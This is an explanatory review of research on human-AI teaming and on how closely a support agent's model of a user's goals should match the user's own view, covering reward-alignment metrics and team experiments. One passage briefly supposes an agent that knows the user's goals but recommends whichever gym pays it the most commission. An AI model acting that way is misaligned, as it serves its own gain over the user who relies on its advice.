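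An alternative is to compare similarity judgements. The person and the agent each judge how alike pairs of items are, and the researcher measures the distance between the two sets of judgements. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values (2023)* reports that the closer an agent's judgements were to human ones, the better it did on measures of value alignment. In the experiments with human data, these measures were the agent's average reward and the number of immoral actions it took. Similarity judgements therefore seem to capture something useful, but they concern how the agent represents things, not what a particular person wants. John and his agent may both judge running and cycling to be similar, even if the agent believes he loves both activities when he actually finds them boring.

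### What John reports

Researchers can inspect the agent's user model, at least if it is in a readable form, but they can only infer John's self-model from what he says or does. Any score therefore compares the user model with a report, which depends on his memory, his mood and how he interprets the question. He may also choose not to tell a researcher about some of his motives, for example that he exercises mainly to look better than his brother.

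This matters most when the agent obtained its model by asking the user. If John fills in a questionnaire on his first day, the agent stores his answers, and a researcher then gives him the same questionnaire, agreement will be close to 1, but this shows only that the agent can store answers. A more demanding test would reword the questions, ask them some weeks later, or ask about situations that the first questionnaire did not mention.

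John will not always agree with himself, either. If he answers ten questions twice, a week apart, and gives the same answer to nine, it would be unreasonable to expect an agent to score much above 0.9. Lim and Klein's army captains offer a similar yardstick, since even these experts agreed only partly with each other. Asking John twice also shows whether a low score comes from the agent's mistakes or from questions that he finds hard to answer. If his answer changes, someone would have to ask him whether he was unsure or had changed his mind.

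### Comparing choices

Another group of measures comes from research on reward functions. A reward function is a rule that assigns scores to actions or outcomes, and an agent built around one tries to get the highest total score. In a simple version, each feature of an outcome has a weight. For John, the features might be how much a week of exercise benefits his health, how varied it is and how little time it takes. Reward alignment is how closely the agent's rule matches the person's preferences.

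Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests, and they took up the validation of such metrics in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (2023). The 2021 tests measure how well a person understands an agent's reward function, which is the reverse of how well an agent understands John. The same formulas work in John's direction if his preferences become the standard:

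- Free response: each party states which features matter and which of them matter more. The score is the number of statements they have in common divided by the number of different statements they make. John names health, variety and time, in that order of importance, which gives three features and three comparisons between them. The agent has only health and time, with health first. They share three statements out of six, so the score is 0.5.
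- Feature selection: the calculation is the same, but the features come from a prepared list that includes irrelevant ones.
- Preference: John picks the best of several possible weeks, and the score is the proportion of times the agent picks the same one.
- Best demonstration: the agent plans what it takes to be the ideal week. If the best possible week is worth 8 points to John and the agent's plan is worth 6, the plan loses a quarter of the available value and scores 0.75.

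The last test requires a number for what each week is worth to John, which he is unlikely to have. The preference test is much easier to carry out and is a version of agreement in which every question in Q is a choice. Researchers have no standard test, so Sanneman and Shah propose several, and they also want to compare the results from different kinds of answer. They warn that showing people a reward function may not be enough, since someone can know all the features and their weights and still be unable to turn them into a good plan. The same is true of support agents, such as the one that knew John wanted variety but sent him to a closed pool.

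Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, work in the direction that John needs. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's ranking of possible outcomes with a reward function's ranking. In a user study, practitioners had to choose between reward functions, and 91 per cent said that seeing the score, alone or with a visualisation, improved their understanding of the functions. Participants took about twice as long on average without the score as with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and three participants made no mistakes without it. The study shows that such a score can help specialists check a reward function, but it did not involve users of a support agent.

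Rankings avoid some problems with wording and features, because John only has to say which week he would prefer. But they don't show why two parties agree. The agent that wrongly believes John is injured ranks swimming above running, as he does, and gets a perfect score. A question about his knee would expose the mistake before he asks for a plan that includes football. Questions are therefore better for finding what the agent has wrong, though rankings are a better test of what it will do in the cases they cover.

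Reward alignment also assumes that there is a correct reward function to match. Sanneman and Shah describe a setting in which the human knows the true reward function and the agent must infer it. *Expectation Alignment (2024)* challenges this assumption. People decide what to tell a robot based on how they think the task works and what they think the robot can do, and they may be wrong about both. The paper proves that in some cases no reward function can both look right to the person and produce what the person expects.

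Suppose John wants to swim on Tuesdays and be home by eight. He believes that the local pool is open and that the bus to the other pool takes an hour. In fact, the local pool is closed on Tuesdays and the bus takes ten minutes. John would accept a rule that sends him to the closed pool and reject one that sends him to the other pool, because he would expect to get home at nine. He and the agent could agree perfectly about his goals and still not agree on a rule that achieves them, so Q has to include some questions about pools and buses.

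## Does the theory hold when some team members are artificial agents?

In some experiments, mixed teams of people and artificial agents performed better when their members shared more knowledge, but few of these experiments concern what an agent understands about a person. In the clearest positive result, two robots shared knowledge with each other. Other researchers varied how well people understood the agent and got mixed results. In a Georgia Tech experiment, people worked faster when the agent took them into account, but their scores did not clearly improve.

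### What an agent would have to represent

In 2017, Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams proposed a "shared mental model hypothesis for artificial agents". They reasoned that because shared mental models help human teams, agents that can use them too may make mixed teams more efficient and productive. No control system for agents could use such models at the time, so they designed a framework for building one that could.

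In one imagined emergency, a biological contaminant has reached 50,000 people at a football stadium. A robot finds a victim who needs treatment it cannot give and calls a paramedic. Without a shared mental model, she walks over, asks whether the robot has the supplies, learns that it doesn't and tells it to find some. She then waits while it contacts the other robots one by one. With a shared mental model, the robot already has a record that another robot is carrying the supplies and that heat and protective clothing are tiring the paramedic. It arranges a delivery and tells her the supplies will be there.

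To work like this, an agent needs five kinds of information:

- what each team member can do, can perceive and tends to do
- what each member currently knows, believes, intends and is doing, and how tired or busy the human members are
- rules and obligations, such as who can give orders to whom
- the kinds of activity and equipment the task involves
- the role each member plays in the team

The agent also needs rules for updating this information. One rule is that if a member says something and a teammate hears it, the teammate believes it. Another is that if one member proposes a goal and a second accepts it, both believe that the second now has that goal.

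Rules like these would work well for John's first conversation with his agent. They would not help when he got bored with running, because he said nothing and nobody proposed anything. Scheutz and his co-authors allow for rules about dropping goals, and for a process that learns people's preferences by monitoring them, but they say little about how either would work.

The framework describes how busy a person is far more fully than what she wants. The agent estimates her workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using signals such as how fast she speaks and how much the interval between her heartbeats varies. At 85 or above, she counts as extremely overloaded, and the agents consider taking over some of her tasks. This emphasis on workload makes sense for an emergency team, where members get most of their goals from the job.

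"Shared" also has a different meaning for artificial agents. Members of a human team have separate models that are more or less similar, but Scheutz and his co-authors point out that artificial agents can all use a single model. If a room collapses and one robot adds this fact to the model, every robot has it, as long as they stay in contact. The human members still have to see the collapse or be told about it, and the robots likewise have to learn what the humans know by observing them or being told.

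The framework existed only in parts when it was published. One of those parts shows how a machine's model of a person could be useful. A medic out of radio contact needs a medical kit, and two robots each have one. The nearer robot has a record that she knows about the other robot's kit, but no record that she knows about its own. It infers that she will probably head for the other robot, so it takes its kit to a different location, and the other robot goes to meet her. The robots model what she believes and predict where she will go, but they don't have to infer what she wants, because someone has assigned her the job.

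Five years later, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review by Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, still found it unclear how shared mental models might differ in teams of people and AI agents, under what conditions they form, and how to quantify them. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), by Narayanan and Karen Feigh, who also co-wrote the 2022 review, sorts the research into studies of the AI's model of the task and the human, studies of the human's model of the task and the AI, and studies of the models they share. Only the first group could include an agent's model of a user's goals.

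### Agents that share with each other

The simplest experiments leave people out. In the block-delivery study by Jonker and colleagues, teams of three software agents searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. The agents could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in. The agents in one team did not communicate. In a second team, they shared only facts about the world, such as where they had found a red block. In a third, they shared only intentions, such as which block an agent was about to deliver, and in a fourth they shared both.

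The team that exchanged both kinds of information was the fastest. Exchanging only one kind helped when some colours appeared twice in the order, but not when all six colours were different. Jonker and colleagues suggest that duplicated effort slows a team more when all the colours are different. If the order includes two white blocks and two agents each fetch one, neither trip is wasted.

Knowing a teammate's intentions did little by itself, which matters here because it is fairly close to knowing a user's goals. An agent that knows its teammate is fetching the red block still has to find the white one. But this was a pilot with one team of each kind, and the paper reports no statistical tests. The agents also always told the truth and believed everything they heard, so each had an accurate record of any intention a teammate announced, whereas John's agent can't be sure that its record of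 his goals is accurate.

In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, including Scheutz, implemented part of the 2017 framework and added a human participant. They tested it in a virtual spacecraft, where each participant marked rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover reported their positions. Meanwhile, tubes on the spacecraft kept breaking, and two robots had to repair them. The robots could choose their own tasks, but the participant had to switch off a tube before a robot could repair it.

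In one condition, the two robots used the same store of knowledge. In the other, each had its own store and learned what the other was doing only if the participant told it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the conditions and analysed the results of 13 people in each:

| Average result | Robots with separate knowledge | Robots with shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the task ended (longer is better) | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
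| Accuracy on the map | 63% | 81% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Time taken to repair a tube | 160 seconds | 138 seconds |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The robots with separate knowledge more often ended up in the same wing of the spacecraft, or spent half a minute travelling to a wing that the other robot had just dealt with. Participants could have prevented this by passing on information, but they generally didn't because they were busy with the map. They reported about the same workload in both conditions, probably because those with better-coordinated robots used the time they saved to do more.

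These effects are large for such a small study, but there is reason for caution. The researchers recruited 36 people and excluded ten, eight of them because their task ended very early or they got nothing right on the map. Both criteria depend on the outcomes the study was measuring, and the paper does not report how many of the excluded people came from each condition. If more of them had worked with the robots that shared knowledge, excluding them would have exaggerated the benefit.

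The other problem is that similarity and accuracy are hard to separate, as they are in human teams. The robots with shared knowledge agreed with each other, but they also knew more, because each had everything either had found out. The experiment therefore shows that pooling accurate information helps, but not that the overlap itself does.

Gervits and colleagues present the result as the first empirical support for the 2017 hypothesis, but say the robots did not represent the participant's knowledge or goals. They plan to add this in later work. John's equivalent would be a phone and a watch that share everything they record about him. If the watch detects a swim, the phone will not tell him to exercise an hour later. But if the schedule is out of date, he will get the same unwanted reminder on both.

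### People who understand their machines

In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble and colleagues (2022) had three-member teams with no, one or two AI members allocate scarce resources in a simulated emergency. Teams with AI members developed a common understanding in much the same way as all-human teams, by communicating over repeated rounds. Explicitly sharing goals and talking about actions particularly helped the mixed teams. This suggests that the theory of human teams applies at least partly to mixed ones, and that mixed teams may need to state some things that people usually leave unsaid. However, the researchers varied only the number of AI members and did not vary how much the members' models overlapped.

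Narayanan and Feigh varied the person's model directly. Their 80 participants managed disaster relief in a storm-struck city, deciding where to place food and a generator with the help of two AI agents. Each agent suggested a location for one of the resources and combined data on flooding and no-go areas into a single map, so participants didn't have to study both. The two agents processed the data in the same way and produced identical maps for half the participants, while their maps could conflict for the other half. Within each half, only some participants received an explanation of how the agents worked together and how this affected the maps.

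When the agents agreed, the explanation did not significantly affect decision quality. When the agents disagreed, participants without the explanation made better decisions on average, but took longer and looked at more information. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflicting maps made these participants more vigilant, while the explanation at first gave the others an "illusion of understanding". Participants with the explanation accepted the agents' suggestions more often, but were no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

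Narayanan and Feigh still see long-term benefits in understanding the agents. Participants with the explanation improved by about 1.0 point per task over the 12 tasks, a statistically significant gain, while those without it improved by 0.6 points per task, which was not significant. But each estimate has a standard error of 0.4, so the two rates may not differ. The benefits in speed and effort are clearer. With conflicting agents, participants who had the explanation also found the work less mentally demanding.

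The design of the maps shows that overlap can also hide mistakes. The agents made mistakes in half of the tasks. When they worked from the same understanding, both produced the same wrong map, and the participant had no correct one to compare it with. When they conflicted, only one map was wrong, so the participant could see that something needed checking. Similarly, if John's phone and watch both wrongly recorded that he loved running, he might take longer to notice the mistake than if they contradicted each other.

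### Showing people what the agent has inferred

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested whether it helps to show people an agent's guess about their goal, using a game with 279 participants. Each participant played a "worker" who walked to one of several stations. An AI "fetcher" had to work out which one and bring the right tool there in as few steps as possible.

The fetcher first treats all stations as equally likely. When the worker steps away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With two stations, each starts at 0.5. If the worker takes one step away from the first, its probability falls to 0.025 before rescaling. After rescaling, the second station's probability is 0.5/0.525, or about 0.95, which is just above the threshold at which the fetcher commits to a station. With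 more stations, one step often leaves several equally likely, and the fetcher either moves in a direction that suits all of them or waits.

One group of participants always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could see this by pressing a button, and a third never saw it. The groups did not differ significantly in number of steps, time taken, satisfaction or workload. Chance alone would produce differences in the number of steps at least this large about 96% of the time.

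The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sharing the agent's beliefs improves how people perceive the collaboration. This claim rests on answers to open questions, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers then checked. Of those who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36 per cent expressed confusion about its behaviour, while 49 per cent of those who always saw them described deliberate attempts to influence it. The display may well have helped people understand the fetcher, but the satisfaction questionnaire, which tested more directly whether they liked working with it, showed no clear difference.

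Amitai and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of improvement. The information may have overloaded people at critical moments, even though their average workload did not rise. People may also have misread the goals on the display and so chosen worse routes. More generally, the researchers warn that explanations can fail because they are irrelevant to the user's needs. That could easily happen in this game, since a participant already taking the clearest route has no reason to change it when the display confirms that the fetcher has understood.

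Jonker and colleagues also warn that trying to share everything leads to information overload. This is a greater risk for the person than for the agent. John's agent could easily store a thousand facts about him, but reading them all every morning would be too much for him.

Of the experiments with people, this one comes closest to John's case because the agent models what the person wants. The researchers varied whether people could see the fetcher's model, but the fetcher inferred goals the same way for all three groups, so the study does not test whether a better match between the model and people's goals leads to better help. In this game it almost certainly would, since a fetcher that knew the right station from the start could go straight to the right tool.

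### An agent that takes the person into account

Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, came closer to testing the agent's model of the person. Participants made decisions using maps, with advice from an AI. Some fully understood both the task and the AI, some understood the AI but only part of the task, and some only partly understood both. The researchers also compared two versions of the AI. One, which they describe as having a model of the user, tried to maximise the team's score, while the other tried to maximise its own.

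Participants with an incomplete understanding of the task scored about 13 per cent lower than those who understood everything, and those who also lacked an understanding of the AI scored about 22 per cent lower. Scores were 5.3 per cent higher when the AI had a model of the user, but this difference was not statistically significant (standard error 3.8), and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to a gain of about 13 per cent.

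The AI's model of the user had clearer effects on effort. Without it, people took about eight seconds longer and made about five more clicks to get information, and they found the work more mentally demanding. People who understood the AI could make up for the missing model, but they had to work harder.

It worked better for the user and the AI to understand each other than for the AI to take account of a user who did not understand it. In the one-sided case, people made little effort, and their scores were lower and varied more. They may have accepted the AI's suggestions without checking them, although the results do not establish this. Walsh reports a similar pattern in her dissertation, where two-way models improved performance and one-way models had both good and bad effects.

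These findings are preliminary, and the presentation that reports them gives no sample size. The experiment also may not have varied the AI's model. An AI that maximises the team's score has a different aim from one that maximises its own, but both could have the same knowledge. For example, an agent could have a perfect record of John's goals and still recommend whichever gym paid it the most commission.

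In other experiments, the same researchers did model individual people, but only how they decide, not what they want. A program used participants' behaviour alone to separate people who took mental shortcuts from people who compared the options more thoroughly. It agreed with the researchers' classification in about 92 per cent of cases with a map of Chicago and 81 per cent with a map of Houston. An agent could use such a classification to decide how much detail to show John, but not to find out why he exercises.

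The gap is wider than a count of these studies suggests, because in every experiment with people the researchers set the goals, such as repairing tubes or walking to a station. Participants did not have to work out what they wanted, and they could not change their goals halfway through. A support agent has to deal with users who do both, so even a perfect model of the participants' goals in one of these experiments would be much simpler than a good model of John's.

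### Is the agent's data a mental model?

Psychologists define mental models largely by what they do, so if a data structure helps an agent describe, explain and predict things, it seems fussy not to call it a mental model. The measure of agreement between models also doesn't depend on what the models are made of. Some researchers would still object that a robot's database is not a mental model, and that the comparison with human teams therefore fails from the start.

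But not every data structure can serve as a mental model. A bare list of days and activities might let John's agent predict that he will go running on Tuesday, but not explain why he stopped running. A semantic user model better qualifies because it includes his reasons. Scheutz and colleagues apply a similar standard when they complain that other roboticists have used "mental model" for things like a robot's own simulated moods.

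The two kinds of model also differ. Narayanan and Feigh describe people's mental models as sparse approximations that change as people interact with a system. Agents can copy a database exactly, and several can use the same one. Gervits and colleagues compare their robots' shared knowledge to a "blackboard", an established design in which several programs read from and write to a common store. Their results would presumably have been the same if they had called it a blackboard instead of a shared mental model.

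An agent may help John more when its record of his goals is right, whether or not we call this match a shared mental model. The name matters when someone uses evidence from human teams to support this claim. In those teams, members who share a model can each anticipate what the others will do and adjust to them. If John's agent only stores a schedule and sends reminders, he has to do all the anticipating and adjusting, and the studies of soldiers and student pilots provide little evidence about the pair. They are more relevant to an agent that uses its model to predict what he will do and adjusts its own behaviour to fit.

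### Is the agent a teammate?

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US scientific advisory body, cites a definition of a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. John and his agent meet most of this definition, since they have different roles and depend on each other. The agent needs information from John, and he needs its reminders. It is harder to say whether they have a common goal. The agent works towards John's goal because someone designed it to, but unlike John, it will not mind if he is still unfit by the summer.

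The difficulty also arises in more conventional teams. *'Human-AI Teaming'*, a review of the report, notes that a shared mental model suggests aligned goals, but the report's committee found it unclear what goal alignment means. One reason is that goals exist at different levels, so ground troops and pilots on the same mission can have quite different immediate goals.

Narayanan and Feigh study human-AI teams, but they call that label "dubious" for much of the existing research. In many experiments, the person and the AI have the same information and responsibilities, which makes them a group rather than a team. This is one reason Narayanan and Feigh gave their own agents separate jobs.

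Other critics reject the idea of an AI teammate altogether. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the dispute to the early 1960s, when J.C.R. Licklider wanted people to work with computers as they would with a colleague, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend people's own abilities. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, a present-day critic, argues for "supertools", which automate a great deal but leave the person in control. On this view, calling AI a teammate makes it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

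The word may also encourage people to expect too much. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report in an overview that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust, and that trust tends to decline over time because people overestimate the AI at first. But they also say these teams often underperform because of poor mutual understanding. A defender of the team approach can take this as a reason to work on shared mental models rather than abandon them.

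A supertool would need an accurate user model as much as a teammate would, since even an ordinary calendar can schedule John's run for the wrong day. The tool and teammate views differ more about what should happen when the models disagree. Either human teammate can give way to settle a difference, and a measure of sharedness treats both solutions as equally good. The score would rise as much if John resigned himself to running every Tuesday as if the agent learned that he wanted to swim. Someone who regards the agent as John's tool would count only the agent's learning as an improvement.

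## Why should a match with the user's self-model improve an agent's support?

A support agent uses its user model to decide how to help, so if the model is wrong about what the user wants, the help may be wrong too. This is the simplest reason to expect a closer match between the user model and the user's self-model to improve support. But some errors in a user model never affect what the agent does, and an agent that knows exactly what a person wants can still help badly. The evidence that a closer match improves support is fairly direct in experiments with simulated people but only indirect in studies of real people.

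### The argument

Chen and colleagues make their argument in a few sentences. It depends on four premises:

- Members of human teams perform better when their mental models overlap.
- This also holds when some members are artificial agents.
- A user and a support agent are a team that works towards the user's goal.
- The overlap that matters in this team is between the agent's model of the user's goals and the user's own model of them.

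There is reasonable evidence for the first premise and much less for the second. Whether the third is true depends on what counts as a team. The argument depends most on the fourth, which Chen and colleagues don't argue for separately. Even if soldiers perform better because they agree about their tasks, it doesn't follow that John and his agent need to agree about John.

Their paper also suggests a more direct argument, which works even if John and the agent are not a team. The agent chooses its support by reasoning from its user model. The support should suit John if that model agrees with his self-model, he is right about what he wants or needs, and the agent reasons well. Chen and colleagues mostly assume that John is right about himself, because they treat users as the ultimate source of information about their own needs.

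In *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, Chen (2026) concludes that an agent whose user model always reflects the user's self-model perfectly is "more likely" to give support that fits the user's needs.

### Three matches, and how they fail

Chen and colleagues distinguish three matches:

- between the agent's support and what the user wants or needs
- between the agent's user model and the user's self-model
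- between the user's actual behaviour and the behaviour they desire

The last of these fails whenever John intends to go running but stays on the sofa. He may need more support, or a different kind. He may also have changed his mind about running, in which case the user model is out of date.

Chen and colleagues say that the match between support and needs includes the other two. Taken literally, this would make their claim true by definition, because any mismatch between the models would already count as bad support. The claim is worth testing only if each match is defined separately.

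They give three main reasons why support stops fitting the user. The agent's reasoning can be faulty, its understanding of the user can be wrong from the start, or something can change. The change may be in the context, in the user's internal state (such as stress or tiredness), or in the behaviour the user desires. Any of these could leave John with a reminder he doesn't want:

| Cause | How John gets an unwanted reminder to run | Does the agent's record of his goals need correcting? |
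|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | The agent knows he wants variety but repeats last week's plan | No |
| Wrong from the start | John said he could run, and the agent recorded that he loves running | Yes |
| Change in context | It starts to rain | No |
| Change in internal state | He comes home exhausted | No |
| Change in desired behaviour | He gets bored and wants variety | Yes |

Chen and colleagues attribute John's outdated schedule to a change in his desired behaviour. But perhaps John always wanted variety and the agent never asked. His complaint would sound the same, but the remedy would differ. An agent should check in regularly if its users change their minds, but ask better questions in the first conversation if it missed something at the start.

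Only two of the five causes involve a wrong record of John's goals. Similarly, only one of the six scenarios that Chen and colleagues showed to focus groups has a problem caused by a mismatch between the user model and the self-model. Two involve a change in context, two involve a change in internal state, and in the remaining one the support is right by accident. The researchers chose the scenarios for variety, so these numbers don't show how common each cause is. They do suggest that an agent with a perfect record of John's goals could still give him unsuitable support, such as sending him out in the rain.

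The same complaint can also have different causes. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) discusses a user who refuses to go running because it is raining. The proposed agent treats some facts as certain and follows rules, such as "if it is not raining, suggest a run", unless something contradicts them. When the rules allow several plans, it chooses between them using an order of preference.

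John's complaint could mean that the agent failed to detect the rain, that he would rather not run in the rain, or that the agent should never suggest running in the rain. If the agent missed the rain but concludes that John dislikes running, it will stop suggesting runs on dry days too, and its user model will be worse than before he complained. Wolff and colleagues designed a dialogue to find the cause of such a complaint, but had not yet tested it with users.

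### When a mismatch changes a choice

Suppose the agent has to choose between a run, a swim and a day of rest for John. Each option has a score from 0 to 1 for fitness, variety and recovery:

| Option | Fitness | Variety | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Swim | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Rest | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

John gives fitness and variety a weight of 0.4 each and recovery a weight of 0.2. To him, swimming is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The next table repeats this calculation for all three options, and for three agents that have John's weights wrong:

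| Weights for fitness, variety and recovery | Run | Swim | Rest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.28 | Swim |
| Fitness-only agent, nearly (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Run |
| Moderate agent (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.24 | Swim |
| Variety-only agent (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Swim |

The fitness-only agent chooses running for John. By his own weights, running is worth 0.44 and swimming 0.72, so he loses 0.28. The moderate agent also overestimates how much he cares about fitness, but it chooses swimming, so he loses nothing. If its other two weights stayed equal, its weight on fitness could rise to about 0.71 before the agent switched to running.

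The variety-only agent makes the right choice, although its weights differ from John's by a total of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the fitness-only agent. So an agent with a lower sharedness score can give better help in at least one case. Differences do harm only when they change a choice, including the choice of what to say. If the agent congratulates John on the calories he burned when he was just pleased to be doing something new, he may feel that it doesn't understand him.

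A close match is still valuable because it limits how much John can lose from any choice the agent makes. The agent turns down the swim only if another option is at least as good by the agent's weights. John's loss therefore cannot exceed the amount by which he and the agent disagree about the gap between those two options. With scores between 0 and 1, that amount is at most the total difference between their weights. If the weights differ by 0.1 in total, John loses at most 0.1, whatever the options are. This guarantee assumes that John and the agent agree on the scores, such as how much variety a swim offers, and that the agent calculates correctly.

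An agent can also protect John by allowing for its own uncertainty. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to keep several hypotheses about a person's goal, with a probability for each, so that a helper can take them all into account. Suppose John's agent thinks his true weights and the fitness-only weights are equally likely. Averaging the two sets of values gives 0.63 for running and 0.71 for swimming, so the agent chooses swimming. It would choose running only if it were more than about 68 per cent sure of the fitness-only weights.

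Such an agent must also decide when it knows enough to act. Zhang and colleagues point out that a helper that takes too long to infer the goal can offer little help, while one that commits to the wrong goal may have to undo a lot of work.

### Right by accident

Chen's dissertation gives in full the scenario where the agent's support is right by accident. The agent suggests that John cycle to work to improve his health. He does, but only because cycling is better for the environment than driving. The agent is wrong about his reason, but its suggestion still suits him. A single piece of support can therefore be good even when the agent's user model doesn't match the user's self-model.

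Then a new bus stop opens in front of John's house, and he starts taking the bus because it is convenient and better for the environment than driving. An agent that knew why he cycled could have predicted this. The agent in the scenario had recorded a different reason, and in one version of the conversation it tells him that it thought he wanted to be more physically active. John replies that he does, which is why he has an exercise schedule. Trying to convince him that health matters would do little good. It might be more useful to find him exercise to replace the cycling.

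The variety-only agent has the same problem if the pool closes. John would now rather run (0.44) than rest (0.28), but the agent scores rest higher (0.20 against 0.10), which leaves him 0.16 worse off. The fitness-only agent, which made the wrong choice while the pool was open, now makes the right one. One good suggestion is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the user. Understanding matters more as the agent handles more situations. An agent that only reminds John to take a daily pill may not need to know why he takes it unless he stops.

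### Knowing the goal and still helping badly

A good match is not enough either, because an agent may know what John wants and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that infers people's motives from screenshots of their computer use. The agent told one participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed that there was a tension but disagreed with the agent's judgement that it was bad for him. An agent that acted on this judgement might have cleared his evenings for work.

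The agent may also help in the wrong way. *Smart Help* (2024), a paper on household robots, tested a helper that knew exactly what a simulated person was trying to do. This helper completed the task better and faster than the others, but scored relatively low on one measure because it simply took over. That may be welcome when the goal is to set the table, but if John's goal is to get fit, he gains nothing when someone else does his running. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a student who has a chatbot do her homework when she needs to learn the subject.

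Even excellent advice won't help John if he ignores it. Chen notes that researchers on behaviour change often consider the working alliance more relevant than shared mental models. A working alliance consists of shared goals, agreement on tasks and a bond between the helper and the person who wants to change. According to Chen, it is a major predictor of whether people follow treatment advice, whereas shared mental models seem more relevant to teams whose members all take an active part in a task.

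The two ideas are related, because John's agent can hardly share his goals without knowing what they are. But the agent could know them in detail and still irritate him so much that he deletes it.

### Tests with simulated people

Researchers can test directly whether a better match causes better help by giving a simulated person a goal and controlling whether the helper knows it. In *Smart Help*, a helper that pursued a randomly chosen goal helped about as little as one that acted at random. The helper that knew the true goal did much better on most measures.

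*NOPA* (2023), a study of simulated home assistants, reports a speedup of 1.29 on household tasks for a helper that knew the person's true goal. Another helper did not infer the goal but tried to keep the person's options open, a strategy called empowerment, and its speedup was low. The ranking of the helpers stayed the same when human participants controlled the simulated person.

A wrong model can also be worse than none. In experiments in *AvE* (2020), a helper moved blocks while a simulated person tried to reach a goal. One version of the helper estimated the goal from a list of possibilities. The success rate fell significantly when the list was too long or did not include the true goal. Sometimes the helper put a block on the goal. The person could then only wait beside it, which gave the helper no further clue about where the goal was, so neither could make progress.

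In these experiments, the empowerment strategy had a much higher success rate than goal inference, although it worked badly in *NOPA*. The tasks may explain the difference, because clearing a path helps almost anyone who wants to get somewhere, while fetching a plate helps only someone who needs one. Similarly, John's agent could keep his evenings free without knowing much about him, but it would need to know more before booking him a swimming lesson.

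These studies are good evidence that knowing a person's goal can improve the help an agent gives. But each simulated person had a definite goal that someone else had set. John's self-model also includes his reasons and priorities, which a researcher can't set for him.

### Evidence from real users

The study by Zhao and colleagues is closer to John's situation because the participants' goals were their own. Their system records what people do, groups these observations to infer motives, and then looks for patterns in those motives across several days. For example, it inferred that one participant used productivity tools with the intention of working but did not always go on to work. An existing system produced a simpler statement, that he used a particular website to time his work sessions.

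Nine participants rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. They found the statements about motives much more revealing than those from the existing system (1.17 against −0.37). Average accuracy ratings did not differ statistically significantly (1.30 against 1.72). Because the participants judged accuracy against their own view of themselves, these ratings roughly measure the match between a user model and a self-model.

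The researchers then recruited 12 other people and had an agent propose ways to help with tasks such as writing a research paper. Half of the proposals drew on the inferred motives, and half used only information about the task. Participants rated each proposal from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Using inferred motives | Using task information |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses underlying needs | 4.60 | 3.84 |
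| Immediately useful | 4.87 | 4.87 |

The difference in meeting underlying needs was statistically significant. One participant was writing a report on AI and social media. Using only task information, the agent offered to outline it. When the agent also considered that she switched between websites if her work felt uncertain, it offered to divide the writing into small steps with planned breaks.

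Knowing people's motives therefore seems to help an agent propose better support. But the study does not show that a closer match with the self-model produces better support. Zhao and colleagues compared proposals made with and without information about motives, rather than proposals based on accurate and inaccurate models. They also do not report whether participants who found the statements about themselves more accurate received better proposals.

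The ratings mostly concern what the agent offered to do. The agent tried to carry out a sample of its proposals and completed about 72 per cent of them, and participants rated the quality of that work slightly below neutral. Some participants said they learned things about themselves from the system. In those cases, the agent may have been useful because its model included things that the user's self-model lacked.

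Tailored advice may also be more persuasive. Chen reports that Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin studied a health adviser that explained its recommendations using the user's own beliefs and goals. These explanations increased people's intention to change their behaviour significantly more than untailored advice did. This fits the claim that agents should know their users' goals, but tailored advice might also persuade people because it feels personal. The result also concerns intentions, and people who intend to exercise often don't.

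*Substance over Style* (2025), a study of conversational coaching agents, reports that users were more satisfied when they thought the agent understood what they told it and helped them understand and frame their goal. These are users' impressions, which may differ from how well the agent actually understood them. Someone who likes an agent may also rate it highly on everything.

None of these studies with real users measures how closely the user model matches the self-model and tests whether support improves with a closer match. Chen's dissertation did not measure changes in behaviour either. It assumes that dialogues about users' needs change behaviour by making support more relevant and acceptable.

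Learning about their goals may also make users less satisfied, as they were in *Substance over Style* when the agent explored why they had those goals. John's agent may need to know his reasons to help him when circumstances change, but he may not enjoy being asked for them.

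## Should an agent infer a user's goals or ask about them?

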